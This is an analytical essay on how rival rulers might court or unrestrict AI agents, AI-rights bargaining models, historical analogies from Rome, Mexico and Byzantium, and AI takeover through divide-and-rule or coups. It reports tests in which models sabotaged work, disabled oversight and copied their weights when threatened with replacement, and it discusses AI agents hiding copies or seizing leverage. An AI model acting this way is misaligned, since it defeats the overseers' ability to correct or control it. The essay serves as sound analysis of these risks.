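The first was an argument among the leaders of AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions in reporting for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had publicly rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

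Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage without substantially changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

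This looks a little like courting. Mills described Anthropic as leading in AI development, so rivals that were behind it were appealing to a wider public, as Schattschneider would have expected. But Amodei appealed to the same public, and all of them may have been sincere. They were also running companies, not a state, and the dispute gave the public no new power over those companies.

The executives did have practical reasons to care about public opinion. Mills reported that some AI leaders feared that talk of handing decisions to AI would add to a political backlash. Williams (2026) doubted Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, and wrote that handing control to AI is popular in some AI circles but extremely unpopular with the public. An unpopular view can hurt a company when voters choose the people who regulate it.

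The second event was the US midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Either way, politicians had a reason to address AI. Castro cited a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that such centres would raise electricity costs.

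The US midterms are weak evidence about manufactured support. *The United States midterms come for AI* (Alexander, 2026) found that AI had mattered mainly as an issue for debate and had not played a major role in producing fake videos or other disturbing material. But successful manipulation might have gone unnoticed.

Voters also used their power directly. Hashim reported that they had passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and that Goldman Sachs had warned of temporary bans that could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in US capacity. Voters had this power because AI companies still needed land and electricity in places where voters made the rules, and still obeyed the law. Elon Musk, whom Hashim counted among the election's biggest losers, responded that data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing right now".

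## Would a ruler give AI systems power of their own to beat a rival?

Once machines did the work and the fighting, ordinary people might have little to offer a losing ruler, while AI systems would have a lot. But a ruler only needs to court the systems that can refuse him.

### What makes an AI system a constituency

Obedient AI is a resource. A fleet of drones that always follows ruler B's orders makes him stronger without giving anyone else a say. The fleet needs electricity and repairs, but it will not switch sides just because ruler A has more of both. If A steals the access codes, he captures the fleet as he might capture a gun.

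Suppose the system that runs the drones is an autonomous AI agent with its own project. The project needs a lot of computing time, and the system will work for whichever ruler provides more. B has to find out what would keep it on his side, and A can try to offer it more. B depends on the system as a constituency, whether or not it is conscious or has formal rights.

An AI agent that cared about human freedom might refuse to help B unless he gave ordinary people the vote. People with nothing to offer either ruler could then regain a share in power through the rulers' rivalry, but only if somebody had already built such agents.

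AI trained to follow the law can restrict a ruler by refusing illegal orders, but he cannot win its support with rewards. He has to win a court case or an election instead.

AI agents may also be better organised than a human crowd. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggested treating millions of copies of one system as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Such copies could all change sides at once, while people usually leave a crowd a few at a time.

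### Why a ruler might accept AI agents as allies

A ruler with enough obedient AI has little reason to deal with agents that can refuse him. B does not have enough, since his strength is 40 and A's is 60. B would prefer to build more systems that obey him, but that takes chips and electricity, and A may control the supply.

B does not become stronger just by setting his own systems free, because they would still run on the same computers. AI agents help him only if they bring something he lacked. For example, they might already run on computers abroad or at companies that neither ruler controls.

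AI systems might also switch from A's side to B's, in which case A would lose the strength that B gained. If agents with a strength of 10 switched, the rulers would be level at 50 each. B would need 20 units of new strength to draw level without taking any from A. Salib and Goldstein thought that an AI system whose goals differed from its owner's might try to escape to a competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom. They were writing about companies, but a rival ruler could make the same offer. The offer would not work on obedient AI, which B could gain only by stealing control of it or by having secretly made it loyal to B beforehand.

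B may also discover that some of his own systems have aims he did not intend. He would normally shut them down or retrain them, but doing so during the contest would weaken him. If these systems supply 10 of his 40 units of strength, losing them would cut his chance of beating A from 40 to 33 per cent, so he does better to keep them if they will accept less than a sixth of the prize. If they would otherwise escape to A, losing them would cut his chance to 30 per cent, and he does better to keep them for any share up to a quarter.

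### The temptation to remove restrictions

A ruler might also give AI systems more freedom because they can then act faster. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagined rival states whose officers at first command drones, then hand almost all control to AI, which can direct tens of millions of drones at once. The states' leaders also program the drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each attack crosses another line and sets off a larger attack, and leaders who want to de-escalate look weak. The resulting war kills nearly everyone. Critch and Tsimerman presented this as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

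A ruler may require his AI systems to wait for human approval, and may also forbid them to copy themselves, change their own code or buy equipment. A system without these restrictions can still be obedient, but its ruler has fewer chances to notice if its aims differ from his and to stop it. A common worry is that if a few people controlled AI and ran the world, they would use ever stronger and less restricted systems to beat one another, until one of them lost control of his systems.

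An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to sensible rulers. Suppose that removing the restrictions on a ruler's AI makes it 50 per cent stronger, but creates a 10 per cent chance that it seizes power from both rulers. The table gives each ruler's chance of ending up in power.

| | B keeps the restrictions | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restrictions | A 60%, B 40% | A 45%, B 45% |
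| A removes them | A 62%, B 28% | A 49%, B 32% |

Each ruler does better by removing the restrictions, whatever the other does. If both remove them, both are worse off than before, and there is a 19 per cent chance that AI takes power from them.

B, the weaker ruler, will accept a larger risk. If the chance of losing control were 15 per cent, A would not remove the restrictions first. B would gain by removing them if A did nothing, but A would then do slightly better by removing them too, which would leave B with only a 29 per cent chance of ending up in power. If the chance of losing control were above 20 per cent, neither ruler would remove the restrictions first.

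### Reasons for restraint

A far-sighted B would expect A to follow him and might therefore leave the restrictions in place. The two could also agree to keep them, if each could inspect the other's systems. Their colleagues would have more reason to enforce this agreement than a ban on courting a human crowd, because B's AI agents could threaten everyone in the ruling circle, including B.

A ruler also has less reason to seek very strong allies, because they can take most of the prize, as the strongest outsiders did in the worked example. Human outsiders seldom become that strong during a quarrel, but AI agents that could copy and improve themselves might.

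B may also fear AI rule more than defeat by A. Suppose losing to A would mean comfortable exile, worth a third of the prize to B, while losing to AI would leave him with nothing. If A kept his restrictions, B would then remove his own only if the risk of losing control was below 10 per cent, instead of 20. A safe way out for the loser therefore makes removing the restrictions less attractive too.

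B could try to gain from the danger without releasing anything, by threatening a release unless A offered him better terms. But A would have to believe that B might carry out the threat, and preparations that convinced A might also provoke an attack.

None of this would restrain a ruler who expected A to kill him, or one who thought the risk was 1 per cent when it was 30 per cent.

### What a ruler could offer

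Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed proposal for bargaining with AI systems. They address conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. In their model, each side can either attack (try to disable the other permanently) or leave the other alone. The table gives each side's payoffs, which are invented to illustrate the structure of the problem.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
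|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides attack, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both end up worse off than if neither had attacked.

A right not to be deleted would make AI systems less afraid, but whether it would remove their reason to attack depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein showed that it might work if humans went on exploiting AI systems but treated them well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to the humans. The AI would then have no reason to attack, because attacking would earn it only 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would be stable. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from attacking, which would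 leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in their treatment would leave humans with less.

Salib and Goldstein therefore preferred rights that let both sides gain. They would allow AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, as companies already can. A contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the courts might not survive to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one giving an AI system some computing time in exchange for designing a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

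This total treats a deal in the distant future as just as valuable as one today. Salib and Goldstein thought that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but a side that discounts it heavily enough will never prefer trade. If the two sides make $N$ deals a year and $\delta$ is again the weight they put on the future, trade is better than a successful attack only if

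$$\frac{3N}{1-\delta}>5{,}000.$$

With $\delta=0.9$, they need at least 167 deals a year. Even then, a side that expects an attack is better off attacking too, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

### Objections to rights for AI

Trade prevents conflict between humans and AI systems only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein replied that AI systems might pay people for work even if the systems could do it better themselves. An AI system that spends an hour maintaining servers cannot spend that hour on something more valuable, so it might hire a human to do the maintenance. They accepted that this arrangement could stop working if people had no useful skills left, or if AI systems wanted the energy that people need to live.

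AI systems could also use their earnings to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. The systems would have to keep records for regulators and would lose money or rights if they broke the rules. An AI system that expects to be deleted anyway has little to fear from a fine, so Salib and Goldstein think the rights make such penalties effective.

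Salib and Goldstein thought that rights would make little difference to weak systems, which humans can control, or to very strong ones, which could win a war with almost no losses. For systems in between, they argued that rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise have come at once. But this depends on their assumption that both sides would attack without such rights. If the AI would have remained peaceful, giving it property could make a later conflict worse without preventing an earlier one. They acknowledged that relations between humans and AI might not begin as a prisoner's dilemma.

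Some experts worry that AI rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that existing law could allow a shutdown despite such rights, as long as the decision followed fair procedures. It also suggests that advanced systems may cooperate less if people treat them as objects to delete at will. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI systems, if they are agents in the way people are, must be free to modify themselves and safe from interference they have not agreed to. Salib and Goldstein opposed a right to self-improvement because humans who expected AI systems to become much stronger would have more reason to attack them early.

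### What the law allows now

According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems have no rights or duties under current law, however capable they are. They are property, and their owners may copy, alter or delete them. Some American states have passed laws that explicitly deny AI systems legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids any government body in the state to grant or recognise personhood for AI, as well as for animals, plants and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

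These laws could stop a mayor or a state agency from offering AI systems legal rights to win their support, but they could not stop a ruler who could repeal or ignore them. A ruler could also reward an AI agent without changing the law, by letting it run a company that he owned on paper. The agent would have to trust him not to close the company.

*Against Coercion* predicts that the owners of AI systems will resist recognising the systems' rights. A losing ruler might be an exception, because his rival would own more of them. Suppose ruler A has 60 units of strength and ruler B has 40. If B offered freedom to all AI agents, and those supplying a quarter of each ruler's strength left their owners and joined him, he would have 55 units to A's 45. A could make the same offer, as both factions did to the slaves at Corcyra, but he would stand to lose more of his own property than B.

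### From humanity to one faction

Salib and Goldstein proposed rights that humanity as a whole would grant. Their argument gives less support to one faction using the same rights to win allies. When an AI system sells a vaccine, it and the buyer both gain, and nobody has to lose. If it helps B defeat A, B and the AI may gain, but A loses and the fighting destroys part of what they want. Salib and Goldstein noted that AI systems could come into conflict even if each perfectly shared the goals of the people it served, because those people may be in conflict.

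Contracts also need a court willing to rule against either party. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses the idea that private law rights could let humans and AI systems make believable commitments. But if B controlled the judges, a contract with him would be no more reliable than his word. An off-switch has the same problem, because fair procedures require somebody impartial to decide when to use it, and B would probably want to decide for himself.

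An insecure ruler is also likely to have less time to trade with the AI. Suppose there is an even chance each year that B falls and this trade ends. That risk lowers the effective $\delta$ from 0.9 to 0.45, so the two sides need at least 917 deals a year, instead of 167, to make trade better than a successful attack. The AI agents that B most needs to win over therefore have less reason to value his friendship than a secure government's.

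B could reduce the need for trust by giving an AI agent its reward before the fight, such as full control of a data centre. That control would be hard to take back, and the agent might use it to become B's master, as mercenary generals did in some Greek cities.

### Votes for AI systems

A vote might protect whatever else B had promised. Without one, an AI system could lose its property to a government that taxed it heavily. But Salib and Goldstein pointed out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property without being able to vote, because governments want to keep trading with them. Also, if AI systems mainly used their votes to claim more government spending, humans would lose what the AI systems gained. Salib and Goldstein therefore had no strong view on whether AI systems should vote.

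They did oppose a right for AI systems to reproduce without oversight. Copying a program can take minutes, while raising a child takes years. They warned that AI systems could soon outnumber people many times over, citing work on digital minds by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If each copy had a vote, a politician could create more voters by copying AI systems.

Suppose 100 people vote 60 to 40 for A. If B registers 21 copies of an AI system that supports him, he wins by 61 to 60. A can reply with two copies of his own, and the contest then depends on who can run more copies. If the copies simply obey B, they are not a real constituency, and their votes are equivalent to ballots he filled in himself. If they are autonomous but share the same aims as each other, B has in effect given one ally 21 votes, all of which it could use against him next time.

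Letting copies of AI systems vote would also make votes less useful to human beings. If military AI obeyed the winner of a lawful election, rulers might still have reason to court people, but that obedience would no longer help people if the law counted copies as voters. A would have little reason to accept defeat in an election that B could win by running more copies.

One solution is to give all AI systems together a fixed share of the votes or seats, however many copies exist. According to Appian, Rome did something similar when it put its many new Italian citizens in a few separate tribes. Making more copies would then bring no extra votes or seats, but human parties would still have a reason to court the AI systems, because a group with a tenth of the seats could decide between two evenly matched parties.

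Humans could lose their majority without any ruler planning it. In another scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, people start to see their robots as friends and argue that owning them is a form of slavery. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which are better than humans at winning debates and avoiding scandals. Some countries give these systems individual rights and let them stand for office. Robots then take over most jobs and outnumber human voters. When the robots replace farmland with solar panels, people protest but no longer have the votes or the economic power to stop them.

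Nobody in this story gives AI systems the vote to defeat a rival. But such a rivalry could get them the vote sooner, since a party that expected their support would have a reason to act before its opponents did.

### Do present models have aims to bargain over?

An AI system can bargain only if it has fairly stable aims, understands how an offer would affect them, and can withhold its help. Some models have shown some of these traits in tests. Salib and Goldstein described experiments in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight, or copied what they believed to be their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to another server. The researchers had usually given these models a goal, so the tests are better evidence that models can protect a goal than that they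 have goals of their own.

More recent evidence comes from GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For instance, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. They noticed this reasoning, which they had not tried to provoke, while reading transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training.

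An AI agent would need this kind of reasoning to protect its aims over time, for example by behaving well while its developers could still change it, then pursuing something else after training. But GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guessed that the habit came from trying during training to work out what would earn a reward. If so, it may not reflect any lasting aim that a ruler could satisfy.

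A model that concealed its aims during training could mislead a ruler as well as its developers. He might assume it was obedient and not learn that he had to bargain with it until it refused an order.

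## Do outsiders keep what they were promised, or take over?

After a ruler beats his rival, he may no longer need the people or AI systems that helped him, and if they are still strong, they may no longer need him. Either side may then want to break a promise it made before the fight. The same commitment problem makes rulers distrust one another, but outsiders usually have no court or committee to complain to.

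### What makes a promise last

In the worked example, ruler A had a strength of 60, ruler B had 40, and a group of outsiders could add 50 to either side. Suppose that only B recruits them, promises them 30 per cent of the prize, and wins. He could now attack them to keep everything, or they could attack him. Let $h$ be the strength they still have, and suppose that a second fight would destroy a fraction $c$ of the prize. If each side's chance of winning is again its share of the total strength, neither side gains by attacking as long as the promised share $s$ satisfies

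$$(1-c)\frac{h}{40+h}\;\leq\; s\;\leq\; 1-(1-c)\frac{40}{40+h}.$$

The table gives the two limits if a second fight would destroy a fifth of the prize.

| Strength the outsiders have after the victory | Share below which they attack B | Share above which B attacks them | What happens to a promise of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 29% | B breaks it |
| 20 | 27% | 47% | It holds |
| 50 | 44% | 64% | The outsiders demand more |
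| 200 | 67% | 87% | The outsiders demand much more |

The gap between the limits always equals the fraction of the prize that the second fight would destroy. If the fight would destroy most of the prize, many different bargains could hold, but if one side could attack without damaging anything, hardly any promise would be safe.

B wants his outsider allies to be weaker after the victory. If they kept all 50 units of strength, they could insist on at least 44 per cent of the prize, and B would have done better to stay at peace with A. The outsiders want to keep enough strength to protect their share. In this example, a promise of 30 per cent holds only if they keep between about 6 and 24 units.

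Outsiders can hold on to what they were promised without keeping soldiers. An office or a vote also protects its holders if other people will defend it. Acemoglu and Robinson thought the poor preferred the vote to money because a vote would still give them influence when they could no longer revolt. The knights whom Gaius Gracchus had put on Rome's juries stayed on them for decades after his death, but poor settlers soon lost their land.

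A surviving rival can protect outsiders who are too weak to protect themselves. Suppose the stronger side always wins, B has a strength of 40, and A has fled abroad with a strength of 35. Outsiders with a strength of 10 cannot beat B, but he must avoid driving them to A, because together they would have a strength of 45 and beat him. The outsiders lose this protection if A dies or makes peace with B.

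### Marius's freed slaves

When Marius and Cinna took Rome in 87 BC, their supporters included slaves who had joined them in return for freedom. According to Plutarch's *Life of Marius*, Marius stopped at the gates and said he could not enter until the people repealed his banishment. He gave up the pretence before the vote was finished and went in with a bodyguard picked from these slaves, whom he called the Bardyaei. They killed citizens on his orders.

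In *Sertorius* (1919, translated by Bernadotte Perrin), Plutarch wrote that Marius's slaves became rich and powerful, partly with his permission and partly by murdering their former masters. Sertorius, one of the commanders on the winning side, could not tolerate this, and had about 4,000 of the slaves killed with javelins when they were all camped together.

The *Life of Marius* holds Cinna and Sertorius jointly responsible for the attack. In Appian's version, Cinna had told the slaves in his army several times to stop looting, and his Gallic troops then killed them while they slept. These are probably accounts of the same massacre, and in all of them the slaves' own side killed them.

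Appian thought the slaves deserved what happened to them because they had betrayed their masters. He and Plutarch lived in a society that depended on slavery, so they may have exaggerated the slaves' crimes or taken less notice of similar crimes by free soldiers. Marius and Cinna were also having their enemies murdered at the time.

The slaves had received their freedom, and 4,000 armed men were dangerous enough to attack. They had made enemies of the people they robbed, and they had nowhere else to go, since Sulla, the main surviving rival, was unlikely to welcome runaway slaves. Their strength didn't protect them because they were asleep in one place, where the victors could surprise and kill them without another battle in the city.

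### Tlaxcala and Cortés

Tlaxcala did better. The Aztec Empire surrounded this state in central Mexico but had never conquered it. Its soldiers fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. The archaeologist David Carballo wrote in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that the Tlaxcaltecs supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat. Cortés needed that refuge in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. He returned with a joint army and took the city the next year.

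Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés is good evidence about promises between allies, though it is not a case of a ruler widening political power, because Tlaxcala was not an excluded group inside the Aztec state. The Tlaxcaltecs might have thought of themselves as the patrons and the Spaniards as useful foreigners, since Cortés arrived with only about 500 Spaniards.

According to Carballo, Cortés and his Mesoamerican allies had different ideas of what victory would mean. Mesoamerican states usually taxed the cities they defeated but did not try to control their politics, religion or economy directly. Spain was beginning to build an empire that sought direct control of all three. Cortés's allies could therefore get much less than they expected even if he broke no explicit promise.

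Tlaxcala did remain partly self-governing for the rest of the sixteenth century, as a recognised "Indian Republic", and in 1535 the Spanish king gave it the title of city. Its council later commissioned a painting of the conquest in 87 scenes, with one copy for the king, to support its claims to better treatment. The Tlaxcaltecs especially wanted to avoid *encomienda*, a system that gave Spanish settlers control over native people's labour. The historian Diego Muñoz Camargo sailed to Spain to present a history of Tlaxcala to Philip II. His pictures showed the Tlaxcaltecs welcoming Cortés with turkeys and left out the first battles.

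This worked partly because the king and the settlers had different interests, so the Tlaxcaltecs could appeal to one against the other. Spain also continued to need Tlaxcaltec soldiers, who fought in further conquests from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. In 1591 the viceroy sent Tlaxcaltecs to found six colonies on the northern frontier. One, San Esteban, kept its own government beside a Spanish town for more than two centuries.

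Spain could have treated Tlaxcala much worse, but Tlaxcala could no longer leave the alliance. With the Aztec Empire gone, no other power in the region could balance Spain. Over the following century, epidemics killed most of the native population of central Mexico while Spaniards kept arriving, so the allies who had been far stronger than Cortés in 1519 became weaker with every generation.

### The Ottomans in the Byzantine civil war

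The Byzantine emperor Andronikos III died in 1341, leaving a nine-year-old heir, John V. Andronikos's chief minister, John Kantakouzenos, expected to govern for the boy. While he was away with the army, the empress Anna of Savoy, the patriarch of Constantinople and an official named Alexios Apokaukos dismissed him and took over the regency. Kantakouzenos's supporters proclaimed him emperor, and a civil war began.

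Apokaukos courted the common people by publicising the immense wealth he had confiscated from Kantakouzenos and his friends. Most big landowners supported Kantakouzenos, but most towns in Thrace and Macedonia went over to the regency. Kantakouzenos had to look for help abroad. Stefan Dušan, the ruler of Serbia, supported him at first, then changed sides and took Byzantine territory. By the end of 1345, Dušan held about half of what the empire had ruled in 1341.

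Kantakouzenos relied more on Turkish rulers from across the Aegean. When his friend Umur of Aydin went home to defend his own harbour, Kantakouzenos turned to Orhan, who led the rising Ottoman state, and gave him a daughter in marriage. Anna had also asked Orhan for help. She got 6,000 soldiers from another Turkish ruler, but they plundered Thrace and then joined Kantakouzenos.

Kantakouzenos entered Constantinople in February 1347 and became senior emperor, with John V as his junior colleague. He had waited outside for almost a year because, he wrote in his memoirs, he did not want to turn his Turkish troops loose on the city. But he had reason to justify himself in his memoirs, and his contemporary Nikephoros Gregoras accused him of indecision.

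The peace lasted five years. When John V attacked Kantakouzenos's son Matthew in 1352, Kantakouzenos brought in 10,000 Ottoman soldiers, who recovered the towns of Thrace and looted them. At about this time the Ottomans took Tzympe, a small fortress near Gallipoli. Vasiliev wrote in *A History of the Byzantine Empire* that Turks had probably been settled in the area for some years, but that they did not seem dangerous while they were under Byzantine authority. Kantakouzenos offered the Ottomans money to leave Tzympe, but could not get them out. In March 1354 an earthquake ruined many coastal towns and fortresses, and the Ottomans occupied Gallipoli, which gave them a secure crossing into Europe.

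Orhan did not overthrow his patron, Kantakouzenos, who became a monk after John V deposed him later in 1354 with help from Genoa. The Ottomans took another century to capture Constantinople, and the Black Death and Dušan's conquests had already left the empire very weak. But its rulers kept inviting the Ottomans into their quarrels. John V lost his throne to his son in 1376 and regained it three years later with Ottoman help. During that war the Byzantines gave Gallipoli, which they had recovered, back to the Ottomans.

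Unlike Marius's slaves, Orhan had his own state, which his patron could not destroy in a surprise night attack. He could also gain plunder and land from each campaign, whatever happened to the emperor he was helping. The surviving rivals gave him further protection, because any emperor who tried to expel the Ottomans might drive them to support his enemy. Rivalry between rulers can protect outsiders from betrayal in this way, and it can also help them take over.

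### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

In a short 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to criticise the view that an AI system in a laboratory would need godlike technology to seize power, because it would start with almost no resources and have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He argued that Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean had all begun with very small forces and no such technology. Their guns were slow to reload, and many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

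Kokotajlo described conquest as mainly diplomacy. The conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, and they will if they expect others to. He can defeat his rivals one at a time and use the allies he gains from each victory in the next battle. Kokotajlo estimated that 98 per cent of Cortés's army consisted of native allies. Similarly, a human faction with AI advisers might defeat its rivals and then discover that the advisers were in charge.

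Critics pointed out that smallpox and other European diseases had devastated American societies. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso, and that even the loss of nine tenths of a population could not explain how the conquistadors beat empires thousands of times their size. But an epidemic can also kill a society's leaders and leave it unclear who should replace them. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro's invasion, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. So disease may have helped create the rivalry that Pizarro exploited.

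Disease also weakened Cortés's allies after the victory, when they might otherwise have challenged Spanish rule. Nothing similar would necessarily weaken people who had helped an AI system win, though they might still lose strength if the system replaced them with machines.

The choice of cases is another problem. Asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Cortés and Pizarro nearly failed too. But before looking for another success from the same period, Kokotajlo predicted that he would find one, and he found Afonso in about twenty minutes. This makes it less likely that he had chosen two freak events, but it doesn't show how many expeditions failed for each one that succeeded.

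The conquistadors also seem less impressive given their allies' aims. Commenters on the talk objected to treating native Americans as one group. Peoples hostile to one another were already looking for allies, and the Tlaxcaltecs joined Cortés to defeat an old enemy. Carballo called it a blatant falsehood that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec Empire, since Mesoamericans did most of the fighting, for their own reasons.

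Kokotajlo could accept all this, because his argument depends on local rivalries. A small force can sometimes win control by offering each local faction something it wants, if the factions do not realize in time what they will collectively lose. These cases show that this is possible, but they do not show how likely it is. They also give only limited support to the idea that an isolated AI system could take over. The conquistadors won their wars without depending on help from home, but Spain's ships, settlers and officials kept their allies under Spanish rule for centuries. A comparable AI system would need its own supply of chips and electricity, or people who kept providing them.

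### When the rivals settle with each other

Outsiders can also lose their promised share if the rulers make peace before either wins. Suppose B has promised them a quarter of the prize and has a 60 per cent chance of victory with their help. B can then expect 45 per cent of the prize, A 40 per cent and the outsiders 15 per cent. Both rulers would gain if they made peace, gave the outsiders nothing and split the prize, with 52 per cent for B and 48 per cent for A.

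The two rulers would gain nothing if the outsiders were ready to fight them both. With a strength of 50 against the rulers' combined 100, the outsiders would have a one in three chance of winning, so the rulers together could expect only 67 per cent of the prize instead of 85. Outsiders therefore need to stay organised even when their patron seems loyal.

During the Byzantine civil war, a group in Thessalonica known as the Zealots rose against the aristocracy and supported the regency. When the regent, Anna, made peace with her rival Kantakouzenos in 1347, the Zealots refused to accept it. The regency they had supported was now part of Kantakouzenos's government, and he conquered their city in 1350. European states later did something similar on a much larger scale. They made alliances with African rulers as they competed for colonies, but no African ruler took part in the Berlin conference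 of 1884–85, where the European states agreed on rules for claiming African territory.

Rulers have an interest in keeping different groups of outsiders apart. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a game-theoretic model of people who face a common threat but fight among themselves. Its motivating example is the dispute between those who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its future ones. The model helps explain why such people do better by uniting, and why whoever threatens them does better by dividing them. In an automated state, rulers might similarly tell people that autonomous AI agents are their enemies, and tell the agents the same about people.

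AI agents serving rival rulers might also make a deal with each other against those rulers. If they could take power together, they would not need to leave the rulers a share. But they would then face the same commitment problem. Agents that had just betrayed their rulers would have reason to distrust each other, and victorious revolutionaries have often turned on each other. Humans might be more reliable partners if they could still offer a bargain that independent courts would enforce, but two rulers fighting over a state would probably not have such courts.

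### People and AI systems after a victory

Most people in an automated state would have less protection than Marius's slaves, who at least had weapons. A ruler might need the public's votes for a few weeks, then take away the vote or stop the payments he had promised, much as Mao sent his followers to the countryside. People could do little to fight back.

Competition with other countries would not protect them either. Tom Davidson suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a country with advanced AI would no longer need an empowered population to compete, so a victorious ruler could give his citizens nothing without worrying about falling behind.

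People would do better to get something before the fight that the winner could not easily take back. Military AI that obeyed the law, and that neither ruler could retrain alone, would protect their right to vote much better than a promise made in a speech. They might also look for a patron outside the country, as the Tlaxcaltecs looked to the king of Spain, although the patron would want something in return.

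Capable autonomous AI agents are more like the Ottomans, especially if they run on computers that their patron does not control. During the contest, they could become stronger by copying themselves, acquiring equipment or learning how the patron's forces work. If the agents grew from a strength of 50 to 200 while B's strength stayed at 40, they could insist on at least two thirds of the prize, whatever B had promised them.

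Outsiders might be able to take over without breaking a promise. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, warns that power could pass to AI unintentionally if governments came to depend on it for critical strategic operations. A ruler who used AI agents to defeat one rival would probably need them against the next, and he might stay in office but no longer be able to refuse them anything.

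AI agents that run only on their patron's computers are in a much weaker position. They could lose everything in a surprise attack, like slaves asleep in one camp, because the ruler could switch them off or retrain them without damaging anything he wanted to keep. If they foresaw this, they might hide copies of themselves elsewhere before agreeing to help. The copies might deter him from breaking his word, or they might be preparation for a takeover, and he would struggle to tell which. If he attacked because he was unsure, he could start a war with agents that had meant to honour the agreement. The rights that Salib and Goldstein proposed are meant to reduce this fear.

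### Could a human power grab help AI to take over?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents advanced AI as a dilemma. A misaligned system, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, might disempower humanity. A system that does what some humans want might give them more power than anyone can be trusted with. A coup could lead to both outcomes, because the people who used AI to seize power might later lose it to the AI.

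An online discussion of Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups suggests that a misaligned AI could use divide and rule, as the conquistadors did. It could offer ambitious people chances to gain power and increase its own influence as they accepted. People planning a coup would also tend to do dangerous things with AI. They might train it to hide its loyalties and pass safety audits, use it widely without safeguards, or follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. The possibility of seizing power would also intensify the race to build AI, since the winner could gain control of a whole country and have the loser at its mercy.

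Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the study, added that coup leaders would have to trust their AI because they could not easily use people to check it, since most people would oppose the coup. A legitimate government can ask thousands of engineers, officers and auditors to watch its systems, but a conspirator has to keep most such people away.

Finnveden also gave a reason to think AI takeover would become less likely after a successful coup. The AI would have had an excellent opportunity to take power for itself but handed it to the leader instead, which suggests it was doing what he wanted. A coup could also end the race between companies in that country, and perhaps the international race if the country was far enough ahead.

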